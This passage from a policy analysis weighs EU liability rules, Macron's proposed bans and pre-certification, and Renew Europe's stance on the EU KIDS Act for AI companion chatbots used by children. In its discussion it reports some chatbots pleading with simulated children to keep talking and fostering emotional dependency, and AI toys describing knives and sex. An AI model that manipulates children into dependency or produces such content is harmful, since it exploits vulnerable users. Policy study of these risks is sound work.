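McNamara's remarks at the seminar suggest an argument for new EU liability rules, although Renew Europe did not argue for a new law. The argument would be that families cannot see how a company designed its chatbot, that they cannot prove their case without that evidence, and that existing law neither gives it to them nor makes up for its absence.

Families mostly cannot see how the app was designed. They can read the messages, and data protection law lets them ask for a copy of the personal data the company holds, which should include much of what the app remembered about their child. Researchers can find patterns from outside, as the Trinity team did. But none of this information would reveal that testers had warned a manager about the pleading.

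The claim that families cannot succeed without this evidence is weaker. It is most convincing under fault law, because a company's internal records may be the only proof that it knew about a danger. But a defect can be visible in the conversations themselves. Garcia's lawsuit in the United States survived the companies' motion to dismiss, before any court had examined their internal evidence at trial. Internal records would also do little to prove causation in an individual case. The testers' report shows that the app pleaded with simulated children, but not whether Jule would have become depressed without the app.

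The argument is weakest on existing law, because the new product rules fill much of the gap. BEUC says that individuals face an "insurmountable burden of proof" and that product liability law does not cover psychological harm. It is partly right about psychological harm for products still under the 1985 directive, which does not mention it, but the new directive covers such harm when a doctor has diagnosed an illness. BEUC also wants liability without fault. The new directive already provides this for defective products, whereas the AI Liability Directive would not have done so.

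Some gaps remain. A girl who has given up her friends for a chatbot but has no diagnosis cannot claim under the product rules, and national law may not help her. The new right to disclosure applies only after a claimant has gone to court, so the Wagners would have to risk their €20,000 before finding out whether the testers' report existed. The withdrawn directive would have allowed disclosure requests before a lawsuit, but only for high-risk systems. The Commission would have to extend that idea to companion chatbots to help the Wagners.

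A new law on evidence would not help a family suing a company that has no money, which is a practical concern given Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The new directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but does not require them to. Compulsory insurance for providers of AI companions would probably help these families more than another legal presumption. If the company is outside the EU, the family can sometimes sue its importer or authorised representative instead, but an app that people download directly from an American company may not have either. An app store is liable only in limited circumstances, for instance when it appears to be supplying the app itself and cannot promptly identify a responsible business in the EU.

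A general AI liability law would do more for other victims. Silicon Republic gives the example of job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against. People cannot claim under the product rules for discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant has to rely on other laws and may find it very hard to learn how the system made its choice. The best argument for reviving the directive may therefore have little to do with children and chatbots.

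### The case against one

Business lawyers tend to think the EU has done enough. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* holds that ordinary civil law and the updated product rules should suffice. A firm with corporate clients can be expected to say so, but its main point is probably right for a child with a diagnosed illness. National courts are also deciding AI cases without waiting for a special law. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports a significant German ruling on liability for AI-generated search summaries.

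The internal market committee's objection that a new law would be premature is now stronger in one respect, because the EU has new product rules that no court has applied. If judges readily accept that proof is excessively difficult in chatbot cases, a further presumption would add little. If they decide that a chatbot's output is information and therefore outside the rules, families will urgently need help, but with a different problem from the one the AI Liability Directive addressed. A second liability law would also lead to disputes over which law covers a particular claim.

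A new directive would be slow in any case. The Commission proposed the product rules in September 2022, and they take effect in December 2026, more than four years later. On the same timetable, a liability directive proposed in early 2027 would take effect in 2031, when Jule would be 17. The Wagners' court case could also take several years, and a confidential settlement would give other families little guidance.

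Broader liability, like an overbroad Article 14, could also lead cautious providers to make chatbots that refuse to discuss feelings. Product liability reduces this risk because it requires a defect, and a court should not find one merely because an app offered ordinary sympathy to a child who later became ill. A law that made providers pay for any distress following a conversation would be much more likely to lead to such refusals.

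For children with a diagnosed illness, the case for bringing back a general AI liability directive is weak. Smaller changes are easier to justify, and some could go into laws the EU is already preparing. MEPs could use the KIDS Act to clarify that a breach of Article 14 supports a presumption of defect, and to give families access to a company's test results before they sue. They could also use the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that Galissaire expects to address many of the same design practices. According to BEUC, the Commission's 2025 consultation on that law discussed shifting the burden of proof in online manipulation cases. That shift, combined with a right to compensation, could help the girl who gave up her friends but was never diagnosed.

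The Commission could test whether such changes are needed by taking a case like the Wagners' to lawyers in several member states. It should ask the lawyers how much the parents would have to spend before seeing the testers' report, and whether they would advise the parents to sue.

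## Bans and age limits: Macron's call and Renew Europe's position

If the law had kept the companion app away from Jule Wagner, her parents would not need a lawyer. Emmanuel Macron argued for this kind of protection for children on the evening before Renew Europe's seminar. His party belongs to Renew Europe, but he and the two MEPs asked for rather different things.

### What Macron told Les Echos

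In an interview that the French business newspaper Les Echos put online on 9 November 2026, Macron said that if "certain uses of AI" create a risk to children's mental health or brains, "then it must be banned", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*. *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), a news agency report carried by La Télé, includes a slightly milder sentence, in which he called the present system untenable and said it had to change, up to and including a ban if it was bad.

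Some headlines went further than Macron, who spoke of certain uses of AI. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026), for example, describes a ban on AI itself. His wording is somewhat ambiguous because, in the French, "uses" is plural but the thing to ban is singular. He most likely meant whichever use causes the risk. The agency reports do not quote him naming a use, a product or an age.

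He was more specific about companies, which he said would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and pre-certification", with a study of their models before children could use them. Pre-certification means that someone reviews and approves an AI system before a company offers it to children. Accepting the principle is a weak commitment, since a company can do so and still dispute every detail of how approval would work.

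Macron also promised to push for European regulation and to urge the Americans and Canadians to follow. He listed children as one of three dangers, alongside democratic security and national security, and described the effort as the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. That description fits companion apps poorly, because an app can make a 13-year-old dependent on it with a cheap, two-year-old model that isn't frontier AI.

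### What the French experts recommended

The next day Macron received a report from a commission of experts. The minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, had requested it in February 2026, with particular emphasis on protecting minors. Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* lists the nine members, who included two law professors, an economist and a neuropsychologist. Two psychiatrists, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, chaired it with the AI researcher Serena Villata. They held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). (The Élysée is the French president's office.)

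The most far-reaching recommendation was to require companies to pass a multidisciplinary risk assessment before selling generative AI to the public, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026) adds that the experts took medicines as their model, that products would need a favourable assessment both to enter the market and to stay on it, and that professional tools would be exempt. Le Fil IA publishes machine-written summaries of other outlets' articles, so these details are less certain than the recommendation.

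The experts' proposal is broader than Macron's. He announced a check on models before they reach children, while the commission wanted one for every consumer product, whoever uses it. This would avoid having to decide whether ChatGPT is a product for children, but it would also make adults wait for a new chatbot while assessors studied its effects on 13-year-olds.

The commission also recommended strict limits on flattery and excessively humanlike behaviour, starting at the design stage, a recommendation that overlaps with Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act. It wanted authorities and approved researchers to have access to data on how companies train their models and make money, and on how people use the models. It also wanted schools to teach children about AI from an early age, which would be hard to do if children could not use it. The report by Benyamina, Gaillard and colleagues treats the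 educational benefits as dependent on how a company designs the tool and how children use it. The press accounts do not list a general ban on chatbots for minors among the recommendations.

### The charter published at the Paris Peace Forum

The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, took place on 9 and 10 November. On the second evening, the Élysée published the companies' charter, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). The charter comes from a coalition on children's rights and AI that France, Spain and Kenya launched in July with 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026).

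The charter has a preamble, a set of common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. Two annexes cover the organisation of the research programme and how evaluators will test systems and communicate the results. Before the signing, the Élysée said participants would commit to independent evaluations of generative AI already on the market and to giving access to their models' data.

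The charter does not seem to include Macron's pre-certification. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA : la « pré-certification » annoncée n'est pas dans la charte* (2026) reports that the word "certification" does not appear in the charter and that the companies themselves run the tests before release, "where relevant". An AI system produces this newspaper, so its reporting calls for some caution, but it quotes the charter directly, and the charter's headings mention research and evaluation but not approval.

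The Élysée named OpenAI and Anthropic in advance as participants. Neither makes the kind of companion app that the Trinity team studied, so their signatures would have little effect on Replika or Linky. The National reported in *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) that the United Arab Emirates also joined a French declaration on AI and children, though this may have been a separate text for governments.

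The commitments are voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026). No authority can fine a company for breaking the charter itself. EU consumer law gives codes of conduct some force, because a company that advertises its adherence to a code can mislead consumers by breaking it. This applies only to commitments that are firm and verifiable. A promise to test "where relevant" is probably neither, since the company decides what is relevant.

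Another limit may be the kinds of products covered. According to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), participants made commitments so that AI tools "intended for children" would be tested and evaluated beforehand. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT specifically for children, and a company can label its companion app an adult product and still attract 13-year-olds. If companies apply the phrase literally, they could leave out most of the chatbots that children confide in.

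The charter is separate from the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Élysée had published the evening before. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak. The Paris Call concerns advanced AI in general and does not regulate how chatbots talk to children.

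By early December the visible results of Macron's initiative were the charter and the experts' report, neither of which is law. Le Recul's *ChatGPT et les ados* (2026) reported on 24 November that a decision in France had just struck down age verification. If that decision rested on privacy or freedom of expression, opponents of the KIDS Act could make similar arguments in the EU's courts.

### Four ways to keep a chatbot from a child

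Politicians often use "ban" for several different rules. Jule's app might offer homework help, jokes and a romantic character who tells her he missed her.

Banning a particular use would remove the romantic character, at least for minors, but Jule could still ask for help with fractions. The authority would have to decide what counts as romance, and the company would have to prevent the language model from returning to it.

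A ban on the product would remove the whole app. This is much easier to enforce because an app store can delete the app without an inspector having to read a million conversations. But Jule would lose the homework help along with the character, and the company could return under a new name.

An age limit excludes Jule because she is 13, but it does not change the app. It depends on a reliable age check, and a 16-year-old above the limit would still meet the same character saying the same things.

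Under pre-certification, nobody could offer the app to Jule until a reviewer had approved it. The company would have to show that the app is safe enough, so in case of doubt Jule could not have it. To ban a use, by contrast, an authority normally has to show that the use is dangerous, so in case of doubt the app stays available. The choice between the two matters a great deal because the evidence on children and companions is still poor.

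An audit is weaker than any of these, because the company may be free to release the product whatever the auditor finds. Certification can also vary in strictness. Under the EU's toy rules, a manufacturer can often check its own product and affix the CE mark itself, while no company can sell a new medicine in the EU without official authorisation. Macron mentioned both audit and certification, but it is unclear from the agency reports who would issue the certificate or whether it could be refused.

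### Macron's argument, step by step

His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Some uses of AI put children's mental health or brains at risk.
2. Governments should ban a use that puts children at risk.
3. AI deserves no exemption from this because it is new.
4. Someone can identify the dangerous uses before children encounter them.

He meant the third when he said that AI should not be the "Wild West", and hardly anyone disputes it. He did not state the fourth, but pre-certification would be pointless without it. The others need more work.

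The first premise is plainly true of some uses. Le Courrier de France recounts two examples from the experts' report. One campaign group says that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Another group tested toys with built-in AI and found that they explained where to find knives and talked about sex, and a child loses nothing of value if a toy stops doing this.

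The evidence about children's brains is much weaker. The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study as showing that writing with a chatbot reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. As Le Courrier de France points out, the researchers measured how information flowed between areas of the brain during a 20-minute writing task, and the difference was up to 55% between two of the three groups. The participants were 54 adults in Boston, and the researchers declined to call the difference damage. Someone who lets a chatbot write an essay will use less of their brain for that essay. It would be worrying if children never learned to write, but the study did not examine that.

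The experts also cite a dependency rate of 10.6% among French pupils, which is about 11 of the 107 young people surveyed. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be 6% or 18%. Figures like these justify more research, but they aren't enough to decide which products to ban.

The second premise is too strong, because nearly everything children do carries some risk. Schools teach swimming, for example, although children occasionally drown. Macron presumably meant a risk that is serious and out of proportion to the benefit. That rule is sensible, but applying it means comparing the harm with what children gain and with what they would do instead.

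That last comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose 100,000 children use a companion app and it seriously harms 2% of them, which is 2,000 children. A ban keeps 80,000 of them off such apps altogether, but the other 20,000 find an obscure app whose owner ignores European law. If that app seriously harms 10% of its users, 2,000 children are still harmed, as many as before, and 78,400 children who used the first app without serious harm no longer have a companion app. If it harms only 4%, 800 children are harmed and the ban has prevented 1,200 cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a government considering a ban on a popular product should at least estimate how many children would move to a more harmful one.

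Banning particular uses of chatbots is less likely to push children toward obscure ones. A girl who can still get homework help and conversation from a familiar chatbot has less reason to look for another because it stopped urging her to keep talking at bedtime. Some teenagers would still turn to obscure chatbots for a romantic character.

The losses depend heavily on which kind of ban a government chooses. According to Le Courrier de France's account of the experts' report, a quarter of 12- to 17-year-olds in France use generative AI every day, and the experts found benefits for isolated people and pupils with disabilities. A general ban on chatbots for minors would protect some children from romantic characters, but it would also take away a dyslexic pupil's reading aid. Macron did not ask for a general ban, and his phrase "certain uses" suggests he would not.

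Macron can do little of this alone, which is why he spoke of European regulation. The AI Act is meant to prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems, and many of the large American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, outside the reach of some French rules. French ministers can try to amend the KIDS Act in the Council, but Macron can direct them only until his second and final term ends in May 2027, when the negotiations may well still be under way.

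### Whether pre-certification would work for chatbots

Medicines are an attractive model because their approval system handles the problem Macron raised. A company tests a drug on progressively larger groups of people and submits the results to an agency, which weighs benefits against risks for a particular illness. The agency keeps monitoring the drug after approval and can withdraw it.

Each of these steps is harder for chatbots than for medicines. An approved tablet stays the same, but a companion app may replace its language model several times a year. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. If an app changed its model every three months, two newer versions would be ready before a review of that length had finished. Children would use an old version in the meantime, which might be fine unless the new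 one fixed a fault in how the chatbot responded to suicidal messages.

A certifier could reduce the delay by requiring full review only for larger changes, such as adding long-term memory or a new romantic character, and letting safety fixes through immediately. It would still have to identify significant changes that look small.

Getting evidence of safety is a bigger difficulty. Drug companies can run trials on patients, including children for some medicines, but an ethics committee is unlikely to allow the equivalent trial of a companion app. A certifier that demanded proof of safety would therefore approve almost nothing. If it accepted simulated conversations instead, it would approve apps whose effects on real children nobody had measured, and parents might take the certificate as a guarantee.

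A licensing system could also reduce competition. OpenAI can pay for a long review, but a European company with ten employees may not survive one. A system designed to restrain the largest American companies could protect them from rivals.

These objections apply to requiring a certificate for every chatbot, but not to a narrower system. Regulators could require approval only when a company wants to offer minors the riskiest features: a character that claims to have feelings, a romantic relationship, or a memory of what the child has confided. A tutor without those features could be sold under the ordinary rules. The certifier's task would also be clearer, because it would judge whether the company had good reason to offer a child such a feature rather than whether conversation in general is safe.

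A certificate should not replace a family's right to compensation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company does not escape liability just because a public body approved its product. It can defend itself by showing that compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this defence would rarely cover a chatbot that pleads with a child, because few laws will require that behaviour. A company would still show the judge its certificate, and the judge might well give it some weight.

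### Renew Europe's record on age limits

The November 2026 statement contains no age limit, but Renew Europe had supported one a year earlier. The published text of the Parliament's resolution of 26 November 2025 does not include a breakdown of votes by group, and the resolution could have received its 483 votes in favour without the group's members. But Renew Europe publicly welcomed the result, which suggests that most of them backed it.

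The resolution applies its limit of 16 without parental consent to social media, to video-sharing platforms, and to those AI companions "that present risks to minors". Press summaries tend to omit this condition, which makes the limit depend on risk, as Macron's ban does. Neither explains who would decide which companions are risky. For social media, MEPs also asked for a minimum age of 13 that parents could not waive. For AI companions, they only asked the Commission's expert panel to assess whether 13 would be right.

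In the resolution, MEPs also asked the Commission to consider banning, as a last resort, sites or apps that persistently broke the rules of the Digital Services Act. A company could avoid this ban by complying, whereas Macron's would apply to a product that is dangerous in itself, even if the company cooperated.

MEPs also asked the Commission to consider making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent failures to comply with the rules on minors in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. This might influence managers more than a fine on the company, which they may regard as somebody else's money. But those articles cover only the largest services, such as ChatGPT, so the manager of a small companion app who knowingly left the pleading messages in would not be affected. The resolution also asks the Commission only to "consider" the idea, and does not specify whether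 liability would mean a fine, a disqualification or compensation for victims.

Neither MEP repeated this request at the seminar, as far as the press release shows. McNamara's wish that the people behind design decisions explain themselves comes closest, but it is much milder than penalising them for those decisions.

Cifrová Ostrihoňová was already concerned about AI companions in November 2025, when she raised the death of Sewell Setzer in the Parliament. His case gives a rough idea of what the resolution's age limit could achieve. He was about 14 when he began using Character.AI, and his parents did not know what he was doing on it. With a reliable age check and a limit of 16, the company would have had to ask for their consent, so they would at least have learned that the app existed. They might still have agreed, because in 2023 few parents had reason to think that an app for talking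 to fictional characters could be dangerous.

MEPs recognised some of these limits. They wrote that age checks are not a "silver bullet" and that companies must still make their products safe. They also wanted a check to reveal only whether a user is above the required age, so that companies and governments could not track which services a person visits. Renew Europe's emphasis on design a year later is therefore consistent with the resolution, although the group mentioned only part of it.

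### Why the EU KIDS Act treats chatbots differently from social media

Under the Commission's proposal, a 12-year-old could not open a social network account, and a 14-year-old could do so only with a parent's involvement. The bill sets no minimum age for chatbots, so either child could talk to an AI companion. Instead, it requires providers to offer tools that let parents enable and control access, in addition to the design duties.

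Parliament had asked for the same age limit on social networks and AI chatbots, but the Commission adopted the idea only for social networks. This looks odd if dependency is the concern. A social network may keep a child scrolling for hours, but it does not usually express love for her, as a chatbot can.

Parental tools are also a weak substitute. Parents in the French survey underestimated how many of their younger children used AI every week, and a parent who does not know about an app will not look for its settings. In the resolution, MEPs complained that parents often lack the knowledge to use such tools, which vary between devices and are easy for children to get round. The French experts objected on principle to placing the burden of protection on users or the people around them. The tools may also fail. Le Recul reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews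 products for families, tested ChatGPT's safeguards with an hour of conversation about self-harm, and no alert reached the parents.

The Commission's approach has a reasonable defence, however. Social media is hard for one family to refuse. If everyone in a class of 25 uses the same app to arrange their weekends, a girl whose parents say no may be left out, so a rule that applies to all of them makes refusal easier. Parents can keep their daughter off a companion chatbot such as Replika without cutting her off from her friends, so parental refusal is a more practical protection than it is for social media. But this works only if they know that she uses it, and children can easily keep a companion chatbot secret because nobody else has to be on it.

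The two services also differ in what children would lose. Many pupils use ChatGPT for schoolwork, and a minimum age of 15 would exclude most lower secondary pupils. The Commission could have limited the rule to companions, as MEPs suggested, but that would have given providers a reason to relabel their companions as general assistants.

An age limit might also achieve less than it appears to. According to Le Recul, OpenAI already sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and asks for parental consent for users under 18. Most companion services set the same minimum in their terms, yet some younger children use them regularly. These limits fail mainly because companies barely check ages, which suggests that changing the legal age would accomplish little without better checks, though a properly enforced limit might still work.

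The best compromise would probably be to apply the age limit to specific features. Children under 13 could use a general chatbot, but providers could not let them activate a simulated friend or partner, even with a parent's consent. Children aged 13 to 15 would need a parent's consent to activate one. Parents can't be expected to judge the details of a language model, but they can decide whether their child should have a simulated boyfriend. The rule would cover any app with the feature, so the law would not need to separate companions from assistants. It would need age checks at 13 and 16, and some families would object to proving a child's age for a chatbot that previously required no proof.

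### Macron and the Renew Europe statement compared

Macron and the two MEPs had similar fears. Macron was mainly concerned with whether children should get access at all, while the MEPs focused mostly on how the product behaves once a child has it and what happens if it harms her.

| | Macron, 9 November 2026 | Renew Europe, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A use of AI that puts children's mental health or brains at risk | Features that mimic personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency |
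| Timing | Mainly before children have access | During design and testing, and after harm |
| Who decides | Not specified | The provider first, then the authorities under the EU KIDS Act; courts for compensation |
| Instrument | Bans, pre-certification and European regulation, preceded by a voluntary charter | Binding design duties in the EU KIDS Act; testing and explanation by companies |
| Remedy for a family | None mentioned | Access to redress, raised as a question for the Commission |

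The two positions on features are closer than the word "ban" suggests. If "certain uses" includes a chatbot pretending to be a lonely friend, Article 14 already bans that use for minors when the pretence is likely to create dependency. Macron could support that article without contradicting anything he said in the interview, and Renew Europe could accept a ban on particular uses while still supporting design duties.

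Macron's and Renew Europe's positions also overlap on testing. The charter Macron promoted mostly concerns independent research and evaluation, which is closer to what McNamara and Cifrová Ostrihoňová asked for than to a ban. The MEPs wanted companies to account for their tests, and the charter's annex on communicating results could help with that if companies honour it. A binding rule in the KIDS Act would be more reliable than a voluntary promise by a few large firms.

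Macron's call and Renew Europe's position differ most on products whose risks nobody yet understands. Take a companion app that never pleads with children, passes every short test and has been on sale for a month. Under the duties that Renew Europe described, the company could offer it to 13-year-olds while monitoring what happened, unless an authority found that it was likely to create dependency. Under a strict version of Macron's pre-certification, the company would have to wait for approval. Renew Europe's approach exposes some children to a danger that a review might have caught, while strict pre-certification keeps a possibly useful product from many others until the review is finished. Renew Europe does not reject pre-certification in its statement, but it does not ask for an approval stage either.

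The two positions also clearly differ on redress. Renew Europe at least asks in its press release how easily families can obtain compensation, while the agency reports of Macron's interview don't mention it. A ban or a certificate does not help a child who has already become ill. Macron's approach needs to address compensation too, because some children will get round any ban and a certifier will sometimes approve a harmful product.

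Under a combined policy, the KIDS Act could ban a few uses for minors, require approval for a few more, and apply general design duties to everything else. Families could sue when these protections failed. The difficult negotiation would be over which features go in which category, and neither Macron nor Renew Europe has offered a list.

### The party link

Renaissance, Macron's party, has long been one of the most important in Renew Europe. Valérie Hayer, who led his camp's list in the 2024 European election, became the group's president that year. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP from the same camp, called in 2025 for work on a European digital age limit. Macron's views probably have some influence on the group's policy on children and technology.

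But nothing published about the interview or the seminar shows that the two were coordinated. The press release does not mention Macron, and the agency reports of his interview do not mention Renew Europe. The dates are weak evidence of coordination, because the Paris Peace Forum gave him a reason to speak on 9 November regardless of events in Brussels. Neither of the two MEPs the group quoted belongs to his party.

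Macron's link to Renew Europe will matter more once the Parliament starts amending the KIDS Act. French MEPs could table an amendment on pre-certification, and their Slovak, German and Irish colleagues would then have to vote for or against it. Liberals who worry about licensing small companies have good reasons to hesitate, while those who welcomed an age limit in 2025 might see pre-certification as the next step. Until such a vote, it would be a mistake to attribute Macron's call for bans to the group, or the group's interest in compensation to him.
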